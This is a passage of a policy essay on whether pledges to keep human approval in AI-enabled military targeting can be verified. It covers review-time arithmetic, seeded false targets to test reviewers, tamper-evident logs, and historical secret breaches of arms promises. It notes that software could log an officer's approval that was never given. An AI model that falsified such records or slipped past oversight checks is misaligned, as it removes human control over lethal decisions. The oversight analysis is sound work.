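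In March, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not have enough detail to know whether a person always approved the strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. "My plate is full already," he added. "I'm not looking for detail like that." Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, also lacked information and wanted classified briefings. Both men are among the dozen or so legislators entitled to hear about the most restricted programs. No change to the secrecy rules would make Rogers want more detail.

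Another Republican on the committee, Rob Wittman, was confident that a human was always in the loop. He may well have been right, but that human's approval can still be nominal.

Nobody has publicly established that AI played a part in the deadliest known mistake of the war, a 28 February strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils, according to local authorities. In a letter quoted by Common Dreams, House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Just Security reported in July that commanders had apparently bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, and that the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation. If commanders did bypass the warnings, people made the fatal decision and made it badly, and a pledge of human judgment does not ensure that people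 will decide well.

In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Two months later, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still suggesting what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI and targeting.

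### Four minutes each

Simple arithmetic can show that some human approval is nominal. Suppose an AI system recommends 600 targets a day and a command has five officers to review them, each working an eight-hour shift. Together they have 2,400 minutes, or four minutes for each target if they never take a break. In that time an officer might read a summary and look at a picture, but she could hardly check whether the picture was out of date, find out who else was in the building and consult a lawyer.

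Officers also have less time per target than the average when recommendations arrive in bursts. If 150 of the recommendations arrive in an hour when two officers are on duty, they have 48 seconds for each. To give every target half an hour, the command would need 38 officers instead of five. An inspector could work all this out from a staff roster and a count of recommendations, without understanding anything about the AI model.

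In April 2026, ARI proposed a law that would give an officer at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon used lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. By contrast, the timer in the navy example lets the missile fire if nobody answers in time. A minimum is easy to check and would prevent the hastiest approvals, but five seconds is long enough to stop little more than an obvious mistake.

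Time is also the easiest of the three conditions to measure. To check whether officers have enough information, an inspector would need to see what was on their screens. Freedom to refuse depends partly on what happens to officers who use it. If an officer must write a report every time she rejects a target but can approve one with a click, the command is pushing her towards approval, even if she is formally free to refuse.

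As AI improves, the share of recommendations that officers reject becomes a less useful test of their diligence, because a diligent officer's record looks more like that of one who approves everything. If 1% of the 600 daily recommendations are wrong, careful officers should reject about six a day, and a complete absence of rejections would look suspicious within a week. If only 0.1% are wrong, they should reject about four a week, which is much harder to tell from none.

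Inspectors could measure how carefully officers review AI recommendations, which no roster or log can do, by adapting a test from airport security. Airport X-ray machines sometimes show screeners a false image of a gun or bomb in a real bag to check that they are still looking. An inspector could likewise insert recommendations with a known flaw, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks, and count how many the officers catch. The software would have to block any approved strike on a false target, and commanders would hate the idea in wartime.

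### Letting overseers look later

The best reply to these concerns is that overseers do not have to see everything at the time. *A Boom with Review* (Colaresi 2012) argues that democracies can keep secrets and still hold leaders to account if they have strong retrospective oversight, meaning powers to investigate and publish secret decisions afterward. This includes freedom of information laws that cover national security, legislative powers to investigate, and a free press. Under such oversight, citizens can tolerate secrecy because they expect to learn the truth later, and leaders behave better because they expect their decisions to become public.

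Colaresi tested whether democracies with strong oversight do better in international disputes. He used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each side a strength score and estimates its chance of winning from the two scores. Democracies with strong oversight were more likely to win than democracies without it, and they inflicted more casualties on their enemies. Governments therefore have less reason to fear that oversight will make them lose wars.

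Colaresi's finding is less helpful for judging whether democracies keep their promises, because a country that wins more often and kills more enemy soldiers is not necessarily one that a rival should trust to hold back. Colaresi also did not show directly that oversight helps democracies keep secrets, as *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018) points out. Existing oversight bodies may also focus on other matters. Hernes, a former head of the Norwegian parliament's oversight committee, observed that such bodies rarely examine foreign policy and mostly deal with surveillance of a state's own citizens.

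Still, the expectation of a later investigation could deter a breach, depending on how soon it comes. In the earlier model, a leader lost 100 if exposed, discounted the future by 5% a year and had a 20% yearly chance of leaving office. If nobody leaks but the records are certain to open after T years, the prospect of exposure deters breaches with a one-off gain of up to 100 × e^(−0.25T) if only a leader still in office suffers, and up to 100 × e^(−0.05T) if the leader cares just as much about harm to the party after leaving office.

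| When the records open | Largest gain deterred, if only a sitting leader pays | The same, if the party pays later |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | 60.7 | 90.5 |
| After 10 years | 8.2 | 60.7 |
| After 25 years | 0.2 | 28.7 |

With a 2% yearly chance of a leak and no planned disclosure, the same leader was deterred from breaking the commitment for gains of up to 7.4, or up to 28.6 if the party could be punished later. Opening the records after two years would therefore deter far more than the risk of leaks does. Opening them after 25 years would deter almost nothing if only a sitting leader can be punished, but about as much as the risk of leaks if the party can be punished later. The United States automatically declassifies most old records after 25 years, but even then agencies can withhold details of advanced technology in current weapons. To deter a leader who cares little about the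 party's future, an independent body with access to the secrets would have to report much sooner.

It would also need the right records. The Senate's draft would make the Pentagon keep data on how autonomous weapons select targets, but judging human approval would take more than that:

- every change to the settings that control human approval, with its date and the name of whoever authorised it
- what each officer saw, how long she looked and what she decided
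- staff rosters and the number of recommendations on each shift
- the legal opinions that define words such as "involved" and "major"
- a copy of the AI model as it was that day, with the data it received.

Preserving the model and its input data could make an AI's decision easier to investigate than a person's in one respect. Investigators can run the model again on the same data, change one detail and see whether it still picks the same target, which they cannot do with an officer. This would show what the choice depended on, though it would not fully explain it.

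A large number of strikes need not prevent an investigation either. At an hour each, one investigator would need almost seven years to review 13,000 strikes. Reviewing a random sample of 400 would take ten working weeks and would be enough to estimate the share of nominal approvals to within about five percentage points. Congress would have to pay for the investigators, though, and Just Security reports that the Trump administration has cut the resources for reviewing civilian harm.

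Officials can also falsify records, as American officers did to hide the bombing of Cambodia. To make later tampering detectable, the military could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, so even China could hold it. But it can only expose later changes, so a log that was false from the start would still match.

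*Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014), a Good Authority essay by the political scientist Tobias Gibson, praised Colaresi's work but argued that Congress needs to vet secret actions when they happen because later review comes too late. For a program that lasts for years, a review every two years is a reasonable compromise, because investigators can find a breach while Congress can still stop it.

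A crisis that lasts only hours is too short for that compromise. Suppose a president fears losing a fleet tonight and orders the navy to stop requiring human approval. Investigators may reveal the order in two years, but voters may forgive it if it saved the fleet, and after a defeat the president will have more serious problems than a broken pledge. The navy might also stop sending detailed logs during the battle, to save bandwidth or to avoid revealing its ships' positions.

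China would have to decide that same night whether to switch off human approval on its own ships, long before any investigator could report what the Americans had done.

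## Arms-restraint promises that democracies broke in secret

Oversight after the fact deters a breach only if the truth comes out while it still matters to the people responsible. In seven well-documented cases, an elected government publicly accepted a limit on its weapons or operations, and someone in that government then secretly broke or reinterpreted it. The first public account took from a few weeks to 36 years to appear, and official confirmation took up to half a century.

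### Germany's forbidden army

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men after the First World War and banned an air force. The new republic accepted these terms reluctantly, and its army, the Reichswehr, soon began to evade them, sometimes with the elected cabinet's knowledge and sometimes without it, according to Tscheu (2026), in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*. The Reichswehr also developed weapons in Soviet Russia, out of sight of Allied inspectors. In May 1925, Foreign Minister Gustav Stresemann told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that reports of secret arming were "ridiculous inventions", *Time* reported.

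The *Manchester Guardian* revealed the Russian connection in early December 1926. The Social Democratic newspaper *Vorwärts* followed on 9 December, according to a book extract on the blog Far Outliers (2024). The Social Democrats also learned that dockers in Stettin had seen freighters bring in artillery shells from Russia and had taken extra pay to keep quiet.

On 16 December, Philipp Scheidemann, a leading Social Democrat, described the secret rearmament to the Reichstag, where he was immune from prosecution, and demanded the defence minister's resignation. Members shouted "knave" and "traitor", and the Nationalists walked out, according to the Press Association's *German Politics*.

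The cabinet lost a confidence vote the next day by 249 to 171. Most of the votes against it had motives other than punishing the broken promise, the penalty that theories of democratic commitment predict. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *December 1926* explains that the Social Democrats brought the motion because a party in the government seemed to have ruled out working with them. *Time* reported that the Nationalists joined in partly because they thought the defence minister, Otto Gessler, was too half-hearted a militarist. Gessler kept his post in the next cabinet, and Scheidemann's speech turned moderate politicians against his own party, the Social Democrats.

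Germany kept rearming after the exposure. Later cabinets, including one led by Social Democrats, took over the rearmament from the army. The foreign governments Germany had deceived did little. As Tscheu notes, they already knew of most violations and tolerated them to some extent. The Allied inspectors left Germany in January 1927, about six weeks after the speech.

Journalists faced harsher consequences than ministers. In March 1929, the magazine *Die Weltbühne*, edited by Carl von Ossietzky, published an article by Walter Kreiser accusing the army of secretly building an air force. In November 1931, Germany's supreme court sentenced both men to 18 months in prison. Kreiser fled to France, while Ossietzky served about seven months before an amnesty freed him. After the Nazis took power, the Gestapo arrested and tortured him and sent him to a concentration camp, according to *Carl von Ossietzky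 as Prisoner in a Concentration Camp*, from German History in Documents and Images. He later won the Nobel Peace Prize, and he died in 1938.

Foreigners also learned from the trial what the government wanted to hide. Germany's chief prosecutor had warned in 1922 that charging such journalists with treason did more harm than their articles, because it suggested that the government had something to conceal. The Foreign Office shared this fear and helped delay Ossietzky's trial. After the verdict, the *New York Evening Post* argued that the court had effectively confirmed Kreiser's accusation. A rival could draw the same conclusion today if a government prosecuted an engineer for revealing how its missiles fire.

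Tscheu thinks the treason trials were less one-sided than Ossietzky's fate suggests. Pacifist reporters made mistakes, and the supreme court convicted only eleven journalists of treason for what they published, most of them with communist ties. Prosecutors dropped many other cases. Critics in the republic were therefore fairly free, but most politicians agreed with the army. In 1928 Paul Levi, a Social Democratic lawyer, said that nobody in his party's parliamentary group seriously opposed illegal rearmament.

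Germans resented the Treaty of Versailles because the victors had imposed it. A government that volunteers to keep human judgment in military decisions should find more support at home for its pledge, at least until it starts losing battles because of it.

### Denmark's consent to nuclear weapons in Greenland

In November 1957, the American ambassador asked H.C. Hansen, Denmark's prime minister and foreign minister, whether his government wished to know if the United States stationed nuclear weapons in Greenland, a Danish territory. Hansen's written answer, reproduced in danmarkshistorien.dk's *H.C. Hansen-notatet til USA's ambassadør Val Peterson, 16. november 1957*, mentions "supplies of munition of a special kind" and concludes that the ambassador's remarks did not "give rise to any comments from my side". Hansen told neither his cabinet nor parliament's foreign policy committee. According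 to a State Department telegram (1968), he described the note as informal, personal and highly secret, and limited it to one copy for each side.

Hansen secretly undermined the promise before he made it publicly. According to a Danish general in the Office of the Historian's *Informal Record of Remarks*, Hansen first stated Denmark's policy authoritatively in December 1957, when he told a NATO meeting that Denmark did not want nuclear weapons on its soil. *Den størst mulige fleksibilitet*, a study of Danish nuclear policy from 1956 to 1960, found that the few politicians in charge of security policy were also deceiving the rest of the government.

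American officials took Hansen's silence as consent. The State Department concluded that the United States could do "almost anything, literally, that we want to in Greenland", according to the National Security Archive (2025). Kristensen (2004), in *Denmark's Thulegate*, lists what followed at Thule Air Base:

- four nuclear bombs, and 15 more without their nuclear capsules, from February to December 1958
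- 48 warheads for anti-aircraft missiles, from December 1959 to July 1965.

Bombers also carried nuclear weapons over Greenland almost continuously from 1961 until January 1968, when one caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris, but there was no nuclear explosion. Within hours, Denmark's foreign minister and then its prime minister said publicly that the Danish ban covered Greenland and its airspace, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The State Department looked for Hansen's note to show that he had agreed, but neither the department nor the embassy in Copenhagen could find the American copy.

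After four months of talks, the United States and Denmark reaffirmed that Greenland would be free of nuclear weapons in peacetime. The National Security Archive found that their secret agreement also allowed the weapons in an emergency. Even a crash that released radioactive material and could not be concealed had exposed only part of the breach, and it led to another secret exception.

From 1993, declassified American documents showed that nuclear-armed bombers had routinely flown over Greenland. In June 1995, the Danish government confirmed the flights in a report to parliament and blamed Hansen, who had died in 1960. Foreign Minister Niels Helveg Petersen then assured the press that the weapons had never been on the ground there, but days later the United States informed him by letter that they had.

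Petersen probably believed what he said, which is a problem for a rival that judges a pledge by the speaker's sincerity. A new defence minister could honestly promise that officers approve every strike without knowing that a predecessor had signed an exception.

### Japan's secret understanding on American warships

When Japan and the United States signed their 1960 security treaty, the United States publicly promised to consult Japan before introducing nuclear weapons there. In 1967, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato promised that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. For decades, ministers told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that no nuclear weapons could have entered because the United States had never asked for consultation.

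The argument depended on the meaning of "introduction". A confidential record from January 1960 let American officials treat the word as covering weapons placed on Japanese soil but not weapons on visiting ships. Wampler (2009) recounts that Ambassador Edwin Reischauer explained this reading to Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira in April 1963. Ohira had no Japanese copy of the record, so Reischauer went through the English one with him. The Japanese government did not object afterwards, but it kept telling the Diet that visits by ships carrying such weapons would require consultation.

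Murata, a former vice foreign minister, said that he had learned of the secret understanding from his predecessor and passed it on to his successor. *Revealing "Secret U.S.-Japan Nuclear Understandings"* quotes him as saying, "The Japanese government has been lying to its people."

A senior American official wrote in 1972 that the Japanese government, opposition and media all believed or suspected that American aircraft carriers had nuclear weapons on board. Reischauer confirmed the understanding in a newspaper interview in 1981. In 2000, the leader of the Communist Party made the 1960 record public, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Government reports on Japan-U.S secret pacts* (2010). The government kept denying any secret arrangement, and the Liberal Democratic Party governed for most of the period.

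Confirmation came only after that party lost power. In September 2009, the new foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, ordered an inquiry. Six months later, its expert panel concluded that previous governments had offered "dishonest explanations, including lies, from beginning to end", according to *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov't policy shift* (Tanaka, 2010). The panel found that both governments had deliberately left the question of admitting the ships unclear, so that the ships could come and Japan could deny it. It did not find an explicit agreement to admit them.

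By then, much of the evidence had disappeared. The Japan Times Weekly's *Nuke pact files missing* (2010) reported that a former official had told the Diet that half of the 16 files he had marked as most important were missing, and had suggested that someone had destroyed them. The breach had probably ended long before, after President George H.W. Bush announced in 1991 that the United States would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. His reasons were unrelated to Japanese voters.

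The word "involved" in Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting could serve the same purpose as "introduction" did. Each government can interpret the word in its own way without having to ask what the other means by it.

### Three shorter cases

The United States suspended nuclear tests in October 1958, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. The following June, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory warned that several American weapons might cause a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosives. To find out, the laboratory detonated test versions containing so little uranium or plutonium that a nuclear explosion was impossible. President Dwight Eisenhower approved the experiments on the understanding that each was "not a nuclear weapon test".

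Thorn and Westervelt's *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987) counts 35 such experiments at Los Alamos during the nuclear test moratorium. The most powerful released as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. The experiments made the weapons safer, and Eisenhower had said publicly that "laboratory-type experiments" would continue, so calling them a breach may be too harsh. But nobody had settled whether the moratorium covered them, and the US government decided the question alone and in private. Almost nobody outside the laboratory noticed until Eisenhower's science adviser mentioned the experiments in his 1976 memoir.

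Britain's Labour Party renounced a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons in its 1974 election manifesto. Once in office, it continued Chevaline, a secret project to help Britain's Polaris missiles get past Soviet defences. *Britain and the Chevaline Project* (Baylis and Stoddart, 2003) reports that many cabinet members in four governments did not know about the project. Labour ministers could argue that they were improving an old weapon, not buying a new one. Francis Pym, a Conservative defence secretary, announced the project in January 1980. He said that it would cost about £1 billion and that development was nearly complete (Hansard, 1980), so Parliament learned of it too late to save most of the money.

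A subordinate, rather than a national leader, committed the third breach. President Nixon renounced toxin weapons in February 1970, but a CIA scientist kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison instead of destroying it. The agency found the poison in 1975, and a Senate committee then held public hearings. A subordinate could break a pledge to preserve human judgment in the use of military AI in the same way, by leaving a prohibited setting in place on a ship whose crew had come to rely on it.

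### False records of the bombing of Cambodia

The American bombing of Cambodia is the closest historical parallel to faking a record of human approval, although it broke no arms agreement. The United States claimed to respect Cambodia's official neutrality, but between March 1969 and May 1970 its B-52 bombers flew 3,875 missions against North Vietnamese bases there, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017).

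The bombers took off with orders to hit targets in South Vietnam, and a radar station redirected them in flight. Major Hal Knight, who supervised the radar crews, received the real targets in a plain envelope. After each raid, he burned every paper that showed where the bombs had fallen, and the official report listed the original target. Even the secretary of the Air Force did not know, and the Pentagon later said that people without a need to know "could not perceive a difference" between these flights and ordinary ones.

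Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had suggested keeping the secret from the bomber crews too, but the pilots and navigators would have seen from their instruments that they were over Cambodia. A drone has no crew on board to notice where it is. Software could also falsify records as Knight did, by logging an officer's approval for each strike whether or not an officer had given it, and no one would need to burn any papers.

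The press found out about the bombing within two months. *Raids in Cambodia By U.S. Unprotested* (Beecher, 1969) appeared on the front page of *The New York Times* on 9 May 1969. Kissinger asked the FBI to find the source, and it tapped the phones of 17 officials without finding the source. Congress did not investigate. Cambodia had not protested, and North Vietnam could not complain about attacks on bases that it denied having. A year later, when Nixon sent ground troops into Cambodia, he told television viewers that the United States had not moved against the bases for five years, out of respect for a neutral nation.

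The story had little effect until an insider put his name to it. Knight had received two bad evaluations and lost a promotion because of his misgivings about the false reports, and he had left the Air Force. In December 1972, he wrote to a senator, who passed the letter to Harold Hughes, an opponent of the war on the Armed Services Committee. When the committee asked for records of air operations in Cambodia, the Pentagon sent a report that left out the secret raids. In July 1973, Hughes asked a general at his confirmation hearing whether the raids had happened. The general asked for a closed session, where he said they had. Four days later, the defense secretary publicly confirmed the raids.

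Knight testified that he had helped falsify the records of at least two dozen missions, according to *American Heritage*. Melvin Laird, defense secretary at the time of the raids, denied ordering any falsification. The committee then released a November 1969 memorandum showing that he had approved false reporting, according to *Time*.

No senior official lost a job over the false records that hid the bombing of Cambodia, and in 1974 the House Judiciary Committee left them out of its articles of impeachment against Nixon. But the Air Force removed General John Lavelle from command in 1972 after its inspector general found that he had ordered 28 missions that broke the rules of engagement and led to false reports. He retired at a lower rank, according to *Examining the Lavelle Affair*. Lavelle was probably punished because he appeared to have acted on his own, while the officers who hid the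 Cambodia bombing were carrying out the president's wishes. A secret breach of a pledge to keep human judgment in military AI decisions would be most dangerous to a rival if it came from the top, where punishment is least likely.

### How long the secrets lasted

The years in the table run from the start of each breach, except for Chevaline and the toxin, where they run from the promise. The German figure covers only the work in Russia.

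| Promise | What officials hid | Who knew | Years to first public account | Years to official confirmation | Who exposed it | Penalty for those responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: obey the Versailles limits | Arms work in Russia | Army leaders, some ministers | about 5 | never under the republic | Newspapers, Scheidemann | Cabinet fell, mostly for other reasons |
| Denmark: no nuclear weapons in peacetime | Consent to American weapons in Greenland | Hansen, a few others | 36 | 38 | Declassified American documents | None; Hansen was dead |
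| Japan: let no nuclear weapons in | Understanding about armed ships | Some ministers, senior diplomats | 21 | 50 | Reischauer, then a new government | None |
| United States: no nuclear tests | Tiny explosive experiments | President, advisers, laboratory staff | 16 | 27 | A presidential adviser's memoir | None |
| Britain: no new generation of nuclear weapons | Chevaline | Some ministers, officials, scientists | 5 | 5 | The next government | None |
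| United States: no toxin weapons | CIA's shellfish poison | A few CIA staff | 5 | 5 | CIA, Senate committee | None |
| United States: respect Cambodia's neutrality | B-52 raids | President, a few legislators, part of the military | under 1 | 4 | Beecher, then Knight | None for the false records |

Three of the seven secrets took between 16 and 36 years to come out, three took about five years, and only the bombing of Cambodia reached the press within a year. When officials confirmed a breach, the typical delay was about 16 years. That is longer than most leaders stay in office, which helps explain why the last column is nearly empty. In the earlier model, leaders suffer when a breach is exposed, but in these cases Ossietzky and Knight suffered more for speaking than most of the people they exposed did for the breach.

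An exposure rate calculated from the table leaves out the secrets that never came out, as Grimes's leak rate does. The seven secrets lasted a total of about 88 years before their first public accounts, or one exposure for every 12 or 13 years of secrecy, which is about 8% a year. If seven other programs like these had each stayed hidden for 30 years so far, including them would lower the rate to a little over 2%.

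The average delay is therefore probably an underestimate. A breach that began in 2010 and stayed secret as long as Denmark's would not become public until 2046. Historians write more about a secret that lasted for decades than about one that a newspaper exposed in a week, which biases the average somewhat in the other direction. Officials may also have dropped some plans because they expected a leak, and those plans would leave little trace.

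The table also cannot show how often democracies break these promises, because a kept promise causes no scandal and usually no one writes a book about it. The seven broken promises it lists could be out of ten made or a thousand.

### What a rival can infer from silence

Suppose that Chinese analysts think there is an even chance that the United States is keeping a pledge of human judgment. Five years pass without a leak. The silence should make them somewhat more confident, since a breach might have come out by then, but how much more depends on the exposure rate. If q is their starting belief that the pledge is holding, h is the exposure rate and t is the number of years without a leak, their new belief should be

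q / (q + (1 − q) × e^(−ht))

The last term is the chance that a breach would have stayed secret for that long. The table starts from a belief of 50% and uses the same exposure rates as the earlier model.

| Exposure rate | After 5 years of silence | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year (democracy, leaky program) | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2% a year (democracy, tightly held program) | 52.5% | 55% | 60% |
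| 1% a year (autocracy) | 51% | 52.5% | 55% |

Silence gradually becomes good evidence of compliance if the American program is prone to leaks. If the Pentagon holds it tightly, China learns almost nothing from five years of silence, hardly more than Washington learns from five years of silence from Beijing. An analyst who wanted to be 80% sure of American compliance before advising restraint would have to wait about 14 years if the program were leaky and 69 if it were tightly held.

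Even these figures are too optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that any breach began on the first day. The gain from a breach grows as AI improves, so a government might keep its pledge for four years and break it in the fifth. Four years without a reported breach would then be no evidence that the latest software update complied with the pledge.

Rivals also have spies and satellites, and in several of these cases foreigners knew more than the citizens did. The Allies knew about most of Germany's violations, and the North Vietnamese knew about the American bombing. But a missile battery looks the same from orbit after it is set to fire without an officer's approval. So a rival that used to learn of breaches through its own intelligence might have to depend much more on American whistleblowers.

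### Why elected leaders choose secrecy

Accountability can give a leader a reason to hide a breach. During the Cold War, the United States worked covertly to overthrow the governments of several democracies, including Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in the early 1970s. Crandall, Cox and colleagues (2018) argue in *Covert Operations, Wars, Detainee Destinations, and the Psychology of Democratic Peace* that leaders who want to attack another democracy do it secretly because the public would see an open attack as illegitimate. They found this pattern in historical records of covert military action and of where the United States detained prisoners.

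In a survey experiment reported in *Democratic Peace and Covert Military Force*, Carnegie, Kertzer and Yarhi-Milo (2023) found that people were more favourable to covert intervention against democracies than this theory assumes. Even respondents who most valued transparency weighed it against the advantages they saw in secrecy. The researchers suggest that leaders may choose covert action partly because they expect, correctly, that the public will support it if it comes out.

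Neither account is reassuring about a pledge of human judgment. If Crandall and colleagues are right, voters' disapproval may lead a president to break the pledge secretly instead of keeping it. Suppose a president would certainly lose 20 points of approval by dropping the pledge openly, and would lose 30 if caught breaking it in secret. With a one-in-five chance of exposure, the expected loss from a secret breach is only 6 points, so a president determined to delegate to AI would do it secretly. An autocrat who would lose only 2 points by dropping the pledge openly has much less to fear from his own public, though he might still want to deceive his rival. If Carnegie and colleagues are right, the 30-point estimate is too high, because many voters would forgive a secret breach that seemed to work.

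These studies are about attacks on other democracies, and their results may not apply to rules for military software. Norms against attacking a fellow democracy also would not protect China. Poznansky (2013) argued in *Stasis or Decay?* that even between democracies, restraint can disappear once leaders expect the other country's democracy to collapse. Leaders' willingness to hold back may therefore depend on how they view the other country, and few American politicians view China's government favorably.

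### What exposure changed

The best argument for democracies is that all seven breaches became public, mostly through the democracies' own institutions. By contrast, no Soviet legislator or newspaper exposed the Soviet biological weapons program, which Moscow admitted only in 1992. Scheidemann read out the army's secrets in parliament and remained free afterwards. Denmark gave an independent institute access to its archives, and in 1997 the institute published a two-volume history with copies of 102 documents. Japan declassified about 330 documents.

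Democracies also exposed one another's secrets. Danes and Japanese learned much of what their governments had done from American records, and the Japanese panel regretted that so much of the country's diplomatic history was available mainly in other countries' files. When allies share the use of a weapon, both keep records, and each government has different politicians to protect. But if the US Navy changed its own missiles without telling anyone abroad, no ally would have records of it.

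Some exposures led to reform. Congress's deadline for ending all bombing in Cambodia took effect a month after Knight's story came out, though senators had won that deadline before they knew about the false records. In November 1973, Congress overrode Nixon's veto to pass a law requiring presidents to report when they send forces into combat. After the investigations of 1975, both chambers set up permanent committees to oversee the intelligence agencies. Japan's Foreign Ministry promised to improve how it releases files after 30 years.

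These reforms protect later promises better than promises officials had already broken. Any government that relied on Denmark's promise in 1957 gained nothing from a history published in 1997.

West Germany's 1968 change to its treason law is the reform that best fits a pledge of human judgment. The government said the Ossietzky case could not happen again, according to *Aus der Chronik des Nobelpreises für Carl von Ossietzky* (1969). Under the new law, a fact is not a state secret if it violates internationally agreed arms limits and the government is hiding it from the other parties to the agreement. A journalist could therefore publish proof of such a breach without revealing a state secret, but anyone who took the same proof directly to a foreign power could still go to prison for treason if doing so seriously endangered the country's security.

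The exception would protect someone who exposed a broken pledge of human judgment only if the pledge counted as an agreed arms limit. A treaty that required an officer's consent to every missile launch would probably count, but a minister's remark in a television interview probably would not.

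## Promises that democracies reversed in the open

A government that can lawfully withdraw from a promise has less need to break it in secret. Democracies have often publicly dropped limits on weapons, sometimes on a president's decision alone and sometimes after large majorities in parliament voted to do so. The judges and legislators who might have stopped them usually lacked the power to intervene or did not want to.

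### How hard each kind of promise is to undo

The legal form of a promise determines who has to agree before a government can drop it. The table ranks the main forms from easiest to hardest to undo in the United States.

| Form | Who can undo it | Warning a rival can expect | Pledges of human judgment in this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's remark | The leader | None | The Shenzhen understanding, the Lima statement on nuclear weapons |
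| Department directive | The department's leaders | None | Directive 3000.09 |
| Executive order or presidential memorandum | The president | None | Biden's AI memorandum of October 2024, until June 2026 |
| Ratified treaty | In practice, the president | Often six months | None |
| Statute | Congress and the president | Usually weeks or months of debate | The nuclear policy statement of December 2024 |
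| Constitutional rule | Two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states | Usually a year or more | None |

Treaties rank low because they are much harder to join than to leave. Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty, but presidents claim the power to withdraw alone. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. In December 2023, Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could protect a treaty on human judgment in the same way, but no court has decided whether such a law binds the president.

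A government can loosen even a constitutional limit without amending the constitution. Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war and says the country will never maintain armed forces. Japan has never amended it, but has had a military called the Self-Defense Forces since 1954. In 2014 the cabinet announced a new interpretation of the constitution that lets those forces fight to defend an ally, and parliament passed matching laws in 2015. The change was public, and large crowds protested against it.

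Most existing pledges are in the first three rows, and one has already been withdrawn. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, rescinded Biden's AI memorandum "and associated guidance". This ended the rule against using AI to get around nuclear launch procedures, unless the new guidance repeats it. Some of the new guidance will be in a classified annex, so a rival can see that the old rule was rescinded but may not see what replaced it. The statement Congress passed in December 2024 is still law.

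A treaty on autonomous weapons looks unlikely for now. In September 2026, opposition from the United States and Russia raised doubts that governments meeting in Geneva would agree on any rules (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The forum works by consensus, so either country can block an agreement.

### American exits without a vote

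The United States has left three arms control treaties since 2001, each time with six months' notice and without a vote in Congress. In December 2001, George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet missile defences since 1972. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued over the withdrawal. Judge John Bates ruled that they lacked standing and that the dispute was a political question, which courts do not decide. The treaty ended in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement to ban multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

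Trump gave notice in February 2019 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. He had a stronger case than Bush, because the United States and its NATO allies had concluded that Russia was secretly breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August, and on 18 August the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

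The third exit, in 2020, was from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. This exit also involved ignoring a law, which required the president to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration gave notice without waiting, and Justice Department lawyers argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. Joe Biden, who had criticised the withdrawal as a candidate, decided in 2021 not to rejoin.

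The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 was easier to leave because it was a political commitment, not a treaty. During the negotiations, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump campaigned against the deal and withdrew the United States from it in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year.

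American openness helped Iran in one respect, because the senators had warned it three years in advance that the promise might not last. But Iran had already given up most of its enriched uranium by the time Trump withdrew. A rival that delayed building autonomous weapons in return for an American pledge would also lose time that it could not recover if the United States later reversed the pledge.

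Promises below the level of a treaty can change with each president. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, but its own policy on them has gone back and forth:

- In 1998, Bill Clinton set a goal of joining by 2006 if the military could find alternatives.
- In 2004, Bush abandoned that goal.
- In 2014, Barack Obama gave up the use of these mines outside the Korean Peninsula.
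- In 2020, Trump lifted that restriction.
- In 2022, Biden restored it, though he sent mines to Ukraine two years later.
- In December 2025, a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed Biden's policy.

None of these changes needed a vote. The last was made in an internal memo, which the public learned about from the press. Voters barely noticed most of the changes, so the presidents faced almost no political consequences for breaking the country's promises. They had not made those promises themselves, and each could say that a predecessor had made a mistake.

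### Exits that parliaments approved

Requiring a legislative vote may not be enough to assure a rival that a democracy will keep its promise. In 2025, the parliaments of five European democracies voted to leave the landmine treaty. On 18 March, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had recommended leaving, citing the threat from Russia, and Finland announced the same plan two weeks later. All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and Russia, which never joined the treaty, had laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine.

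| Country | Vote to leave, 2025 | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
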